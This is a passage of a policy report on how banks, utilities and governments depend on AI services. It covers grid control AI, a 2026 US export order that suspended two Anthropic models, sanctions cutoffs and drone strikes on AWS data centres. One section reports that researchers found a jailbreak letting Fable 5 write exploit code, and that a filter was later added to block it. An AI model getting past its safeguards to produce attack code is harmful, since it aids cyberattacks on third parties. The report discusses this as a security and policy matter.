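In closed-loop control, a machine measures the grid, decides what to do and acts without waiting for a person. Ordinary automation does this routinely, but Stewart and colleagues find that power companies are still cautious about letting AI do it, mainly for safety reasons. A model that has only learned patterns from data may recommend something physically impossible, or push voltage or frequency outside safe limits. An attacker could also feed it false measurements.

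Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, would be dangerous on a live grid because the errors could cause blackouts. Engineers therefore train such models on simulated grids, but good simulations are hard to build. One solution is for the AI to propose an action and conventional software to check it against the laws of physics before it takes effect. This also helps resilience, because the utility has to keep the conventional software working.

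The fastest decisions are the least likely to depend on a distant supplier's large AI model, because an answer sent over the internet may arrive too late or not at all. A protective relay, for example, has to act in a fraction of a second. In the arrangement Stewart and colleagues describe, slower AI in the cloud helps plan the next day, and smaller models in local equipment make adjustments in real time.

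Entergy Louisiana is one exception. It uses AI on smart meter data to find transformers that are close to failing and to reroute power automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Stewart and colleagues point out that such a system can also make the grid less reliable if the grid comes to depend on it and it is unavailable. Among the utilities and oil and gas companies in the S&P survey, about a quarter of AI projects funded in the past year were meant to become fully autonomous eventually. That figure does not show how many operate autonomously today.

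The International Society of Automation (2025) proposes "bright-line criteria" for which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control systems, and treats generative AI separately from classical machine learning. This distinction makes sense for a power company because a forecasting model with one narrow output is much easier to test than a chatbot that answers open-ended questions.

### Water and telecommunications

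There is much less evidence about water companies. New York's inquiry covers them, but none of the survey results above gives a separate figure for water. The way water systems work suggests that an AI failure would matter more in treatment than in pumping. Water companies can store treated water in tanks and reservoirs, so if they lose a model that schedules pumps, they may have hours to switch to a fixed timetable or manual operation. But if an AI tool sets the wrong dose of disinfectant, unsafe water can enter the pipes before anyone tests it.

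Engineers at the power company Southern California Edison use a chatbot called Orca to help maintain its internal telecommunications network. They use it to look up equipment, work through fault reports and spot trends, according to Stewart and colleagues. The company runs Orca on a private network with Nvidia technology. If Orca failed, the telecommunications network would keep carrying traffic, but repairs would take longer because engineers would have to search the manuals themselves. This one example cannot represent the large public telephone companies, which may have automated more.

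Most of the detailed evidence for all these sectors comes from the United States, where utilities are least at risk from an American export order. A European or Asian utility that uses the same products may have the same fallback but be more likely to need it.

### Is adoption outrunning safeguards?

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December 2026, argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They conclude that safeguards are cheaper to build in at the start, and that some choices may soon become too expensive to reverse.

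The evidence on adoption supports much of this. CAISO's tool went from pilot to daily use in about a year, and New York's regulators were still asking what utilities had installed. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected standards to lag behind its use. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that companies are adopting AI in industrial systems faster than they are learning to monitor those systems. Dragos sells such monitoring, but Lee also reports that attackers are already inside some industrial networks.

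The evidence is weaker for another of Carnegie's claims, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. The surveys show that AI is widely used, not that it is essential, and the 2026 panel described people who keep the final say. Some safeguards already exist. Large American power companies must meet binding cybersecurity standards for their important control systems, and the panel treated compliance as a requirement from the beginning. The claim that "adoption is outrunning safeguards" probably fits office tools, small utilities and AI that arrives inside software upgrades, but it fits the control rooms of large grid operators less well.

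The internet comparison also fits the risk of attack better than the risk of losing a supplier. Internet connections gave attackers a way into equipment that its designers had never meant to expose, and AI tools with access to control systems could do the same. But a utility that disconnects its equipment from the internet can often still run it with the staff on site. If AI has replaced those staff, losing the AI leaves nobody to do the work.

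### How dependence deepens

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. As with Shelby's contact centre, a company can lose a workable fallback through steps that each look reasonable. It does not replace some of the experienced staff who retire, new employees learn to check the tool's answers but not to produce their own, and eventually nobody maintains the old software.

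The forty hours of review a day in CAISO's figures is roughly the work of five full-time people. If an organisation with that workload kept only two of them after introducing AI and then lost the tool, it could review less than half of each day's requests by hand, and the backlog would grow daily. In places, customer service relies on AI even more. Stewart and colleagues report that a chatbot at the British supplier Octopus Energy handles 44 per cent of customer inquiries, equal to the work of 250 people. Losing the chatbot would not cut off customers' electricity, but a company could not hire and train 250 people during a storm.

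A fallback can also become inadequate even if staff keep their skills. Large data centres' electricity demand now varies with how much computing they are doing, which the weather and time of day do not predict. Stewart and colleagues say that planners face a mix of choices beyond what people can process unaided, and warn that AI could condition people not to understand the system it depends on. An engineer who could plan the grid of 2015 by hand may be unable to plan the grid of 2030 that way, however often they practise. EPRI's Vikas Singhvi told the panel that operators already tend to have less experience of unfamiliar conditions, so AI may be speeding up a loss of experience that began for other reasons.

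AI could also slow the loss of skill. Southern California Edison uses Orca to help train new operators, and CAISO's reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation, which gives them a chance to learn from it. It is unclear whether they do, because the case for skill loss in control rooms still rests more on argument than measurement. A simple, direct test would be to give operators the same simulated emergency before an AI tool arrives and again two years later, both times without AI, and compare how long they take and how many mistakes they make.

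## How can a government decision cut off an AI service?

A government can cut off an AI service by forbidding the company behind it to supply it, without acting against the customer or seizing the machines. The United States did this on the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Within hours, the company switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. The models had been out for three days. Most customers did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

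### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the government had reason to take the report seriously.

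The severity of the jailbreak remains disputed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyber weapon, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), so outsiders could not easily check either account.

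Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Business accounts would also have been hard to sort, because an American bank is not a foreign person but one of its engineers might be, and Anthropic cannot see who is typing.

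Customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost access. Anthropic restored its own services first, and the cloud platforms followed soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
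| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign users | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations for Mythos 5 | Fable 5: none. Mythos 5: more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: approved US organisations, with others to follow |

The exemptions of 26 June went to American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The institutions' foreign employees could also use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any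 time" and that the letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place. American infrastructure operators therefore began to get Mythos 5 back, while foreign operators had no date for regaining access.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the June controls altogether. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of jailbreaks and computing power for government testing. It was still working with the government to give foreign partners access to Mythos 5, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait until September.

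When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. A utility that had tested Fable 5 before 12 June would have needed to test it again in July, because some of its requests might now go to the older model.

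### What customers lost

The order covered two models. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the first evening. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some companies that had tested the earlier Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to it, but ENISA was cut off.

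No public account describes a bank, utility or public service abroad that had to stop an essential function because of the June 2026 directive. The documented effects are smaller. ENISA lost its access, and Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, said Fable 5 was integral to building and running its legal software. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber defences of American allies, but did not name an institution that was attacked as a result.

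This is some evidence that dependence on the newest models was still limited, though it would be stronger if the models had been in use for longer. Few banks could have approved a new model, connected it to their systems and retired the old one between Tuesday and Friday. Banks that had only begun to try Fable 5 could return to Opus 4.8, which they probably still had. The same kind of letter could block every Anthropic model, or one that banks had relied on for a year, which would test them much harder.

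Governments reacted even though essential services kept running. By Monday the British prime minister's office was lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). The order applied to Britain even though it is among the closest allies of the United States and its government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Being in an allied country also did not protect a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor reported that American officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly meaning this company.

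### Was remote use an export?

The Commerce Department relied on law that it normally applies to goods, software and technical know-how. The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act. Under that section, the department can tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

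Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department sends it privately, and it takes effect immediately, with no chance for the public to comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review because none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce was therefore able to stop, on its own, a service that by Anthropic's account had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

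Applying this law to an AI service was new. Earlier American controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. A rule from the Biden administration would have covered model weights too, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. The June letter named the models themselves and required an export licence for a customer's use of them over the internet.

The difficulty with that last step is that a customer can use a model without receiving it. A customer who downloads a model's weights to a server in Frankfurt has received the technology, but one who sends a question from Frankfurt to a server in Virginia receives only text, and the weights stay in Virginia. In three published opinions, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules so long as the customer did not receive the technology or source code. Companies had relied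 on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026.

Congress also seems to have thought the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. As Mayer Brown points out, the bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that authority.

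The ban on foreigners inside the United States depends on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model does not release it. The government could answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The article replies that engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

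Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that description if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But that argument supports controlling particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

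The letter's geographical reach is just as hard to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter also covered Canadian lawyers and Japanese power companies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

The case against the order looks stronger than the case for it, at least where ordinary customers are concerned, but that did not help them, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening while publicly disagreeing with it. A company that ignores an export order risks heavy penalties, so it will usually comply first and dispute the order later. A bank that depends on the service has to plan for being without it until the dispute is settled.

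Legion LegalTech sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports its claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion also argues that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which one of those laws protects from control. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to stop. No court appears to have ruled on the main question, so it remains unsettled whether the government can legally treat remote use as an export, and the department could try it again.

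### From withdrawing a model to approving its release

On the day Commerce exempted the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request, and it shared the partners' names with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

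OpenAI agreed to wait without an export order against it. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework, under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days later the government stopped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI knew this when it made its decision. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

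The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Whether developers can share models matters most to a dependent country, because its security agency may need to test a model before the country's banks rely on it.

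The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but a post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached the same conclusion on 26 June, calling the system involuntary licensing in practice. The label describes what happened to GPT-5.6 reasonably well, but it describes the law less well, since a developer that refused to take part would not be breaking any published rule. The government would have to use some other power against it, such as another export letter with the same legal weaknesses.

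A delayed release does much less immediate harm than a withdrawal. If Washington holds back a new model for two weeks, a foreign grid operator keeps using the old one. The harm builds up over time, particularly in cyber defence. British and euro-area banks were without Mythos even before June. Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access* reported that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, blamed political delays in the United States. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the FSB, which Bailey also chairs, on the threats the model posed to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). A briefing helps regulators understand the danger, but banks still can't use the model to find flaws in their own software.

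### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026).

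The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order, which covered customers who only used a model remotely. Under the draft, a foreign company could keep sending questions to a server in Shanghai but might be unable to install a restricted model in its own building. For an institution that wants a backup under its own control, a limit on installation is more serious than a limit on remote use. The Chinese government could still interrupt a remote service in China in other ways.

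However, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A central bank that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model should therefore be able to keep using it, though later versions may need a licence. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

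### When a government cuts off its own agencies

A country that hosts the leading developers can still lose their services. In early 2026 the Pentagon, the US defence department, was using Claude and wanted Anthropic to lift two restrictions. The company would not allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or for surveillance within the United States. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Claude "exquisite" in late February. On 3 March he formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. The label gave the Pentagon grounds to exclude Claude from its own systems and those of its suppliers.

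The machines, the company and the customer were all American, and the service still worked, but the government no longer allowed the customer to use it. A domestic data centre would not have protected the department's staff from that decision, though a second model from another developer might have. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

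Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But in a narrower case that Anthropic had also brought in Washington, a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the court found the department was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude. An agency deciding in October whether it could rely on Claude therefore faced two conflicting rulings.

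### Two earlier cases involving Microsoft

Sanctions had already interrupted ordinary office software. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European politicians took this as proof that an American company could shut down an international court.

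Microsoft describes the events differently. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped serving the court. According to Microsoft, it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and the court's other accounts continued to work. The company's wording does not make clear who disconnected him. Either way, the sanctions applied to one named person, and his account could be removed without affecting the rest. Anthropic could not do the same in June 2026, because the Commerce Department's order covered billions of people whom the company had no way to identify.

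The second case began on 18 July 2025, when the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs one of the country's largest refineries and is 49 per cent owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Reuters reported that Microsoft suspended Nayara's services a few days later, leaving staff without email or the Teams messaging system. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within about ten days of the sanctions. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

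The Indian company Nayara lost its Microsoft email service because of a European decision, though no government had clearly ordered the American supplier to act. A supplier that does business in many countries must consider the laws of all of them, so customers cannot judge the risk from its home country alone. Its lawyers may prefer to suspend a customer first and study the rules later, and the supplier could suspend an AI service as easily as email.

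Both customers quickly found a substitute. Khan used Proton, and Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email company. Email is relatively easy to replace because many companies offer it and messages travel between them in a standard form. Switching usually takes longer for a company that has built its software around one AI model, because it has to check that the new model gives acceptable answers. Neither interruption involved equipment that had to work from second to second, such as the refinery's controls.

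### Was June 2026 an exception or a precedent?

There are good reasons to see the June 2026 directive as a one-off. The government and Anthropic had been fighting since February, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* included the view that officials were motivated less by fear of the model than by a wish to hurt a company they disliked. Judge Lin's ruling gives that suspicion some support, although it concerned a different decision by a different department.

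The order also ended quickly. A long ban would have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein noted, and some of that damage came anyway. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes two launches as responses to the order. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised access without borders, and Japan's Sakana promoted a model free of "the risk of export controls". Z.ai can hardly have built its model overnight, so probably only the advertising was a response. Even so, a supplier country has a reason to be careful about orders that give its rivals such an easy selling point.

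The evidence that the restrictions set a precedent comes mostly from what happened afterwards. OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration, limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request within two weeks. Kessler told Congress that the tools remained available to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind when he exempted the first Mythos 5 users, and no court has removed the power to impose such restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the final withdrawal was based on the bureau's view of the risks "now presented" by the two models, so the bureau could judge later models differently.

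The two readings are easier to reconcile if sudden shutdowns are considered separately from control over new releases. Switching off a running model worldwide may well be rare, because it angers allies and cuts off American customers too. Government influence over who gets a new model first already looks like normal practice. A central bank should plan for routine delays in getting new models and for the unlikely event of a sudden shutdown, which could come outside working hours.

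A future cutoff could be worse for foreign users than the one in June. American companies lost Fable 5 then along with everyone else, which gave the US government a strong domestic reason to settle. If developers learn to verify their customers' nationality, another order could stop the service abroad and leave it running in the United States. The government would then be under much less pressure to restore service to foreign banks and utilities quickly.

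## How can physical damage or technical failure cut off an AI service?

Physical damage can cut off an AI service even when its models work and no government has banned them. From 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. The cloud failed, and customers in the Gulf lost access to banking apps, payment services and Amazon's own AI service. The June 2026 directive, by contrast, made two models unavailable while the computers that ran them kept working.

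### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Each Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud region contains several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network links, so that a fire at one should not stop the others. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones. AWS's public status log (2026) gives the sequence of events there and in the neighbouring Bahrain region.

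| Date in 2026, local time | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, afternoon | "Objects" hit one zone and start a fire, and firefighters cut the power. The other two zones work normally | No problem reported |
| 2 March, morning | A second zone loses power. Customers cannot start new machines anywhere in the region | One zone loses power after a drone strike nearby |
| 30 April | The region cannot reliably run customers' applications. Amazon expects repairs to take several months | The whole region is down, because a second zone failed in April |
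| 15 September | Amazon gives up on data held only in the first zone | Amazon gives up on data held only in this region |

Three large UAE banks, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, reported disruption. So did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan and the ride-hailing company Careem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said a region-wide IT disruption had made its platforms and mobile app unavailable but did not mention Amazon, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). These accounts cover customer-facing services, and none describes a halt in settlement between banks or gives each bank's recovery time.

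Amazon's advice changed as the damage grew. On the first day it told customers to use the other zones in the UAE, or another region. A bank that restarted its systems in the wrong zone on Sunday evening would have lost them again on Monday morning. By Monday afternoon Amazon was telling customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". That night it suggested moving out of the Middle East. It also confirmed for the first time that drones were responsible, nearly 36 hours after it had first reported a problem, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Until then customers had to decide whether to move without knowing whether Amazon's buildings had been attacked or had simply caught fire.

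Amazon's estimates of repair time changed even more, from hours on Sunday to at least a day on Monday and several months by the end of April. In September it was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had recovered long before then by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out.

### Why AI services share the exposure

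Amazon lists Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Anthropic and other developers, among the affected services in both countries. An AI model needs the same buildings, electricity and network links as a banking app, but it may be easier to stop because accelerators produce so much heat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that destroying some of a data centre's chillers can take the whole site offline (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Chillers usually stand outside, where a drone can reach them.

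An AI service is in one respect easier to recover than a bank's other systems, because the developer keeps identical copies of the model's weights in several places. A bank that lost access to a model in the UAE could in principle use the same model in Germany. That was not possible in June, when the model became unavailable everywhere. The bank's own data are harder to replace. A fraud-screening tool needs customers' payment histories, and if the only copy was in the damaged zone, a model running elsewhere would have no past payments to compare new ones with.

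Moving an AI service also takes spare accelerators, which many cloud regions do not have. Even ordinary computing ran short in March, when Amazon warned that demand in the undamaged UAE zones was slowing the start of new machines and that customers might have to accept a different type of machine. A bank that needs a particular accelerator may not have an acceptable alternative.

AI may also make data centres more attractive targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. The US military was reportedly using Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, during the strikes on Iran. The attacks interrupted civilian banking, but it is not known whether they interrupted any military work. A bank cannot choose the other customers in its cloud provider's buildings, and usually does not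 know who they are.

### Why three zones were not enough

Zones protect customers by keeping copies apart. Amazon designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone. When the first UAE zone lost power, S3 kept working normally. It began to fail about 17 hours later, when the second zone went down.

The third zone was still running, but one zone is often too few. Many databases keep three copies of each record and accept a change only when two of them agree. Otherwise, copies that had lost contact with each other could accept contradictory changes, such as two payments that spend the same money. A single remaining copy can't form a majority, so the database can't accept changes. The failure also disrupted the web page and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems, so some customers lost the controls they needed to move those systems elsewhere.

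The usual case for zones assumes that they fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, whether or not the others fail. The chance that two particular zones fail and the third survives is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099 per cent. There are three such pairs, plus a 0.0001 per cent chance that all three fail, so the chance of losing two or more in a year is about 0.03 per cent, or once in roughly 3,400 years.

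If there is also a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a single event, such as a war or a flood, disabling several zones together, the chance of losing two or more rises nearly eighteenfold, to about 0.53 per cent, or once in 190 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It accounts for most of the risk even though it is only half as likely as the failure of a given zone.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why money would be better spent on a distant backup than on more reliable zones. If the cloud company made every zone ten times more reliable, the risk would fall only from 0.53 to 0.50 per cent, because the shared event would be just as likely. A backup at a distant site with an independent 1 per cent chance of failure would cut the risk of losing everything to about 0.005 per cent.

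The 0.5 is the hard number to estimate. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, so a forecast based on past outages would have put the chance of one close to zero. Sites in different countries can also fail together. Amazon posted its first notices about Bahrain and about the second UAE zone within three minutes of each other. A UAE bank with its backup in Bahrain had both sites exposed to the same war.

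TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* correctly says that the zone failures broke standard recovery plans, but it also describes them as simultaneous. In the UAE they were 17 hours apart, so a bank that treated the first failure as a warning had most of a day to copy its data abroad. In Bahrain customers had about a month, and Amazon says most of them moved in that time. The data that Amazon could not recover there belonged to customers who had not moved in time.

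### Cables, power and software

**Undersea cables.** A remote AI service also fails if the customer cannot reach it. Kahn reports that seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026 the war threatened both that route and the Strait of Hormuz. Several Red Sea cables had already broken in September 2025, when Microsoft warned that traffic through the Middle East on its Azure cloud would be slower. Microsoft rerouted the traffic and the service continued. Countries with many cables can typically reroute traffic this way, and text questions and answers need little capacity. A country with only one or two cables could lose a foreign AI service completely.

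Data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, but these do not help if someone has to switch off the building. In October 2022, batteries caught fire in the basement of a data centre in Pangyo, South Korea, used by the internet company Kakao. Firefighters cut the power, as they later did in the UAE, and Kakao's finance, transport and messaging services failed. According to EPRI's *Failure Event*, Kakao said the sudden loss of power had prevented data recovery.

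**Software.** A software fault can affect more buildings than a fire, because a cloud company runs the same programs in many of them. In October 2025 an error in the automatic system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted the company's Virginia region for most of a day. Customers of British banks were among those affected. Google's outage a year later also affected British banks.

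Amazon's Tokyo region had a smaller failure on the night of 11 November 2026. For nearly six hours, customers had trouble starting new machines or connecting to them, mainly in one zone, but machines that were already running continued to work. A bank already running a second copy of its AI tool would have been fine, but one that planned to start the copy in an emergency might have been unable to. For part of that time, Amazon's data on machine health were also missing or late, so some customers could not rely on their alarms to show whether a machine was working.

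### When the grid needs AI and AI needs the grid

The interdependence of electricity and AI becomes dangerous during a large blackout. Most big power plants need electricity to run the pumps, fans and control systems that get them started. Operators therefore restore power through a process called a black start, beginning with a few plants that can start on their own, often hydroelectric dams or small gas turbines. Those plants energise a stretch of line, the line supplies a larger plant, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced.

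After a grid collapses, an AI tool could help operators choose which lines and customers to reconnect first. The data centre that runs the tool may well have enough diesel to last through the blackout. But operators who reach it over a public network could lose their connection before they finish restoring power, because phone masts and other network equipment often have batteries for only a few hours. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed on 28 April 2025, many people lost mobile service as the day went on, and Spain did not have its whole transmission network back until early the next morning.

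Operators who had come to rely on an AI tool to restart the grid would lose it if a blackout cut power to the data centre running it. They might then have to reconnect the data centre before a hospital or a water-pumping station. No public account describes a grid in this position, and control rooms still have written plans for a black start, which is a restart after a total blackout. Two fairly simple measures would help operators avoid this dependence: running the tool on a control-room server backed up by the building's own generator, and making staff practise a restart without the tool.

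### The fire at Daejeon

Physical damage can cut off a service even when a country owns the building and employs the staff. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded at South Korea's main government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and the government shut down 551 others as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Officials later corrected the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709. The failure affected the post office, mobile identity cards, the main portal for public services and the website for booking cremations. The interior ministry announced on 30 December that every system was working again, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

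The government permanently lost 858 terabytes of data, nearly all of it from G-Drive, where officials stored their work documents. About 191,000 officials at 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there because the drive was too large and slow to back up elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, and the centre's director said that the only other notable loss was data from the day of the fire.

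Recovery took three months because the data had survived but the government had to find or build machines to use it on. Only 28 of the 647 systems in the first count had standby servers ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. A central bank that stores a copy of an open-weight model but has no spare accelerators would be in the same position.

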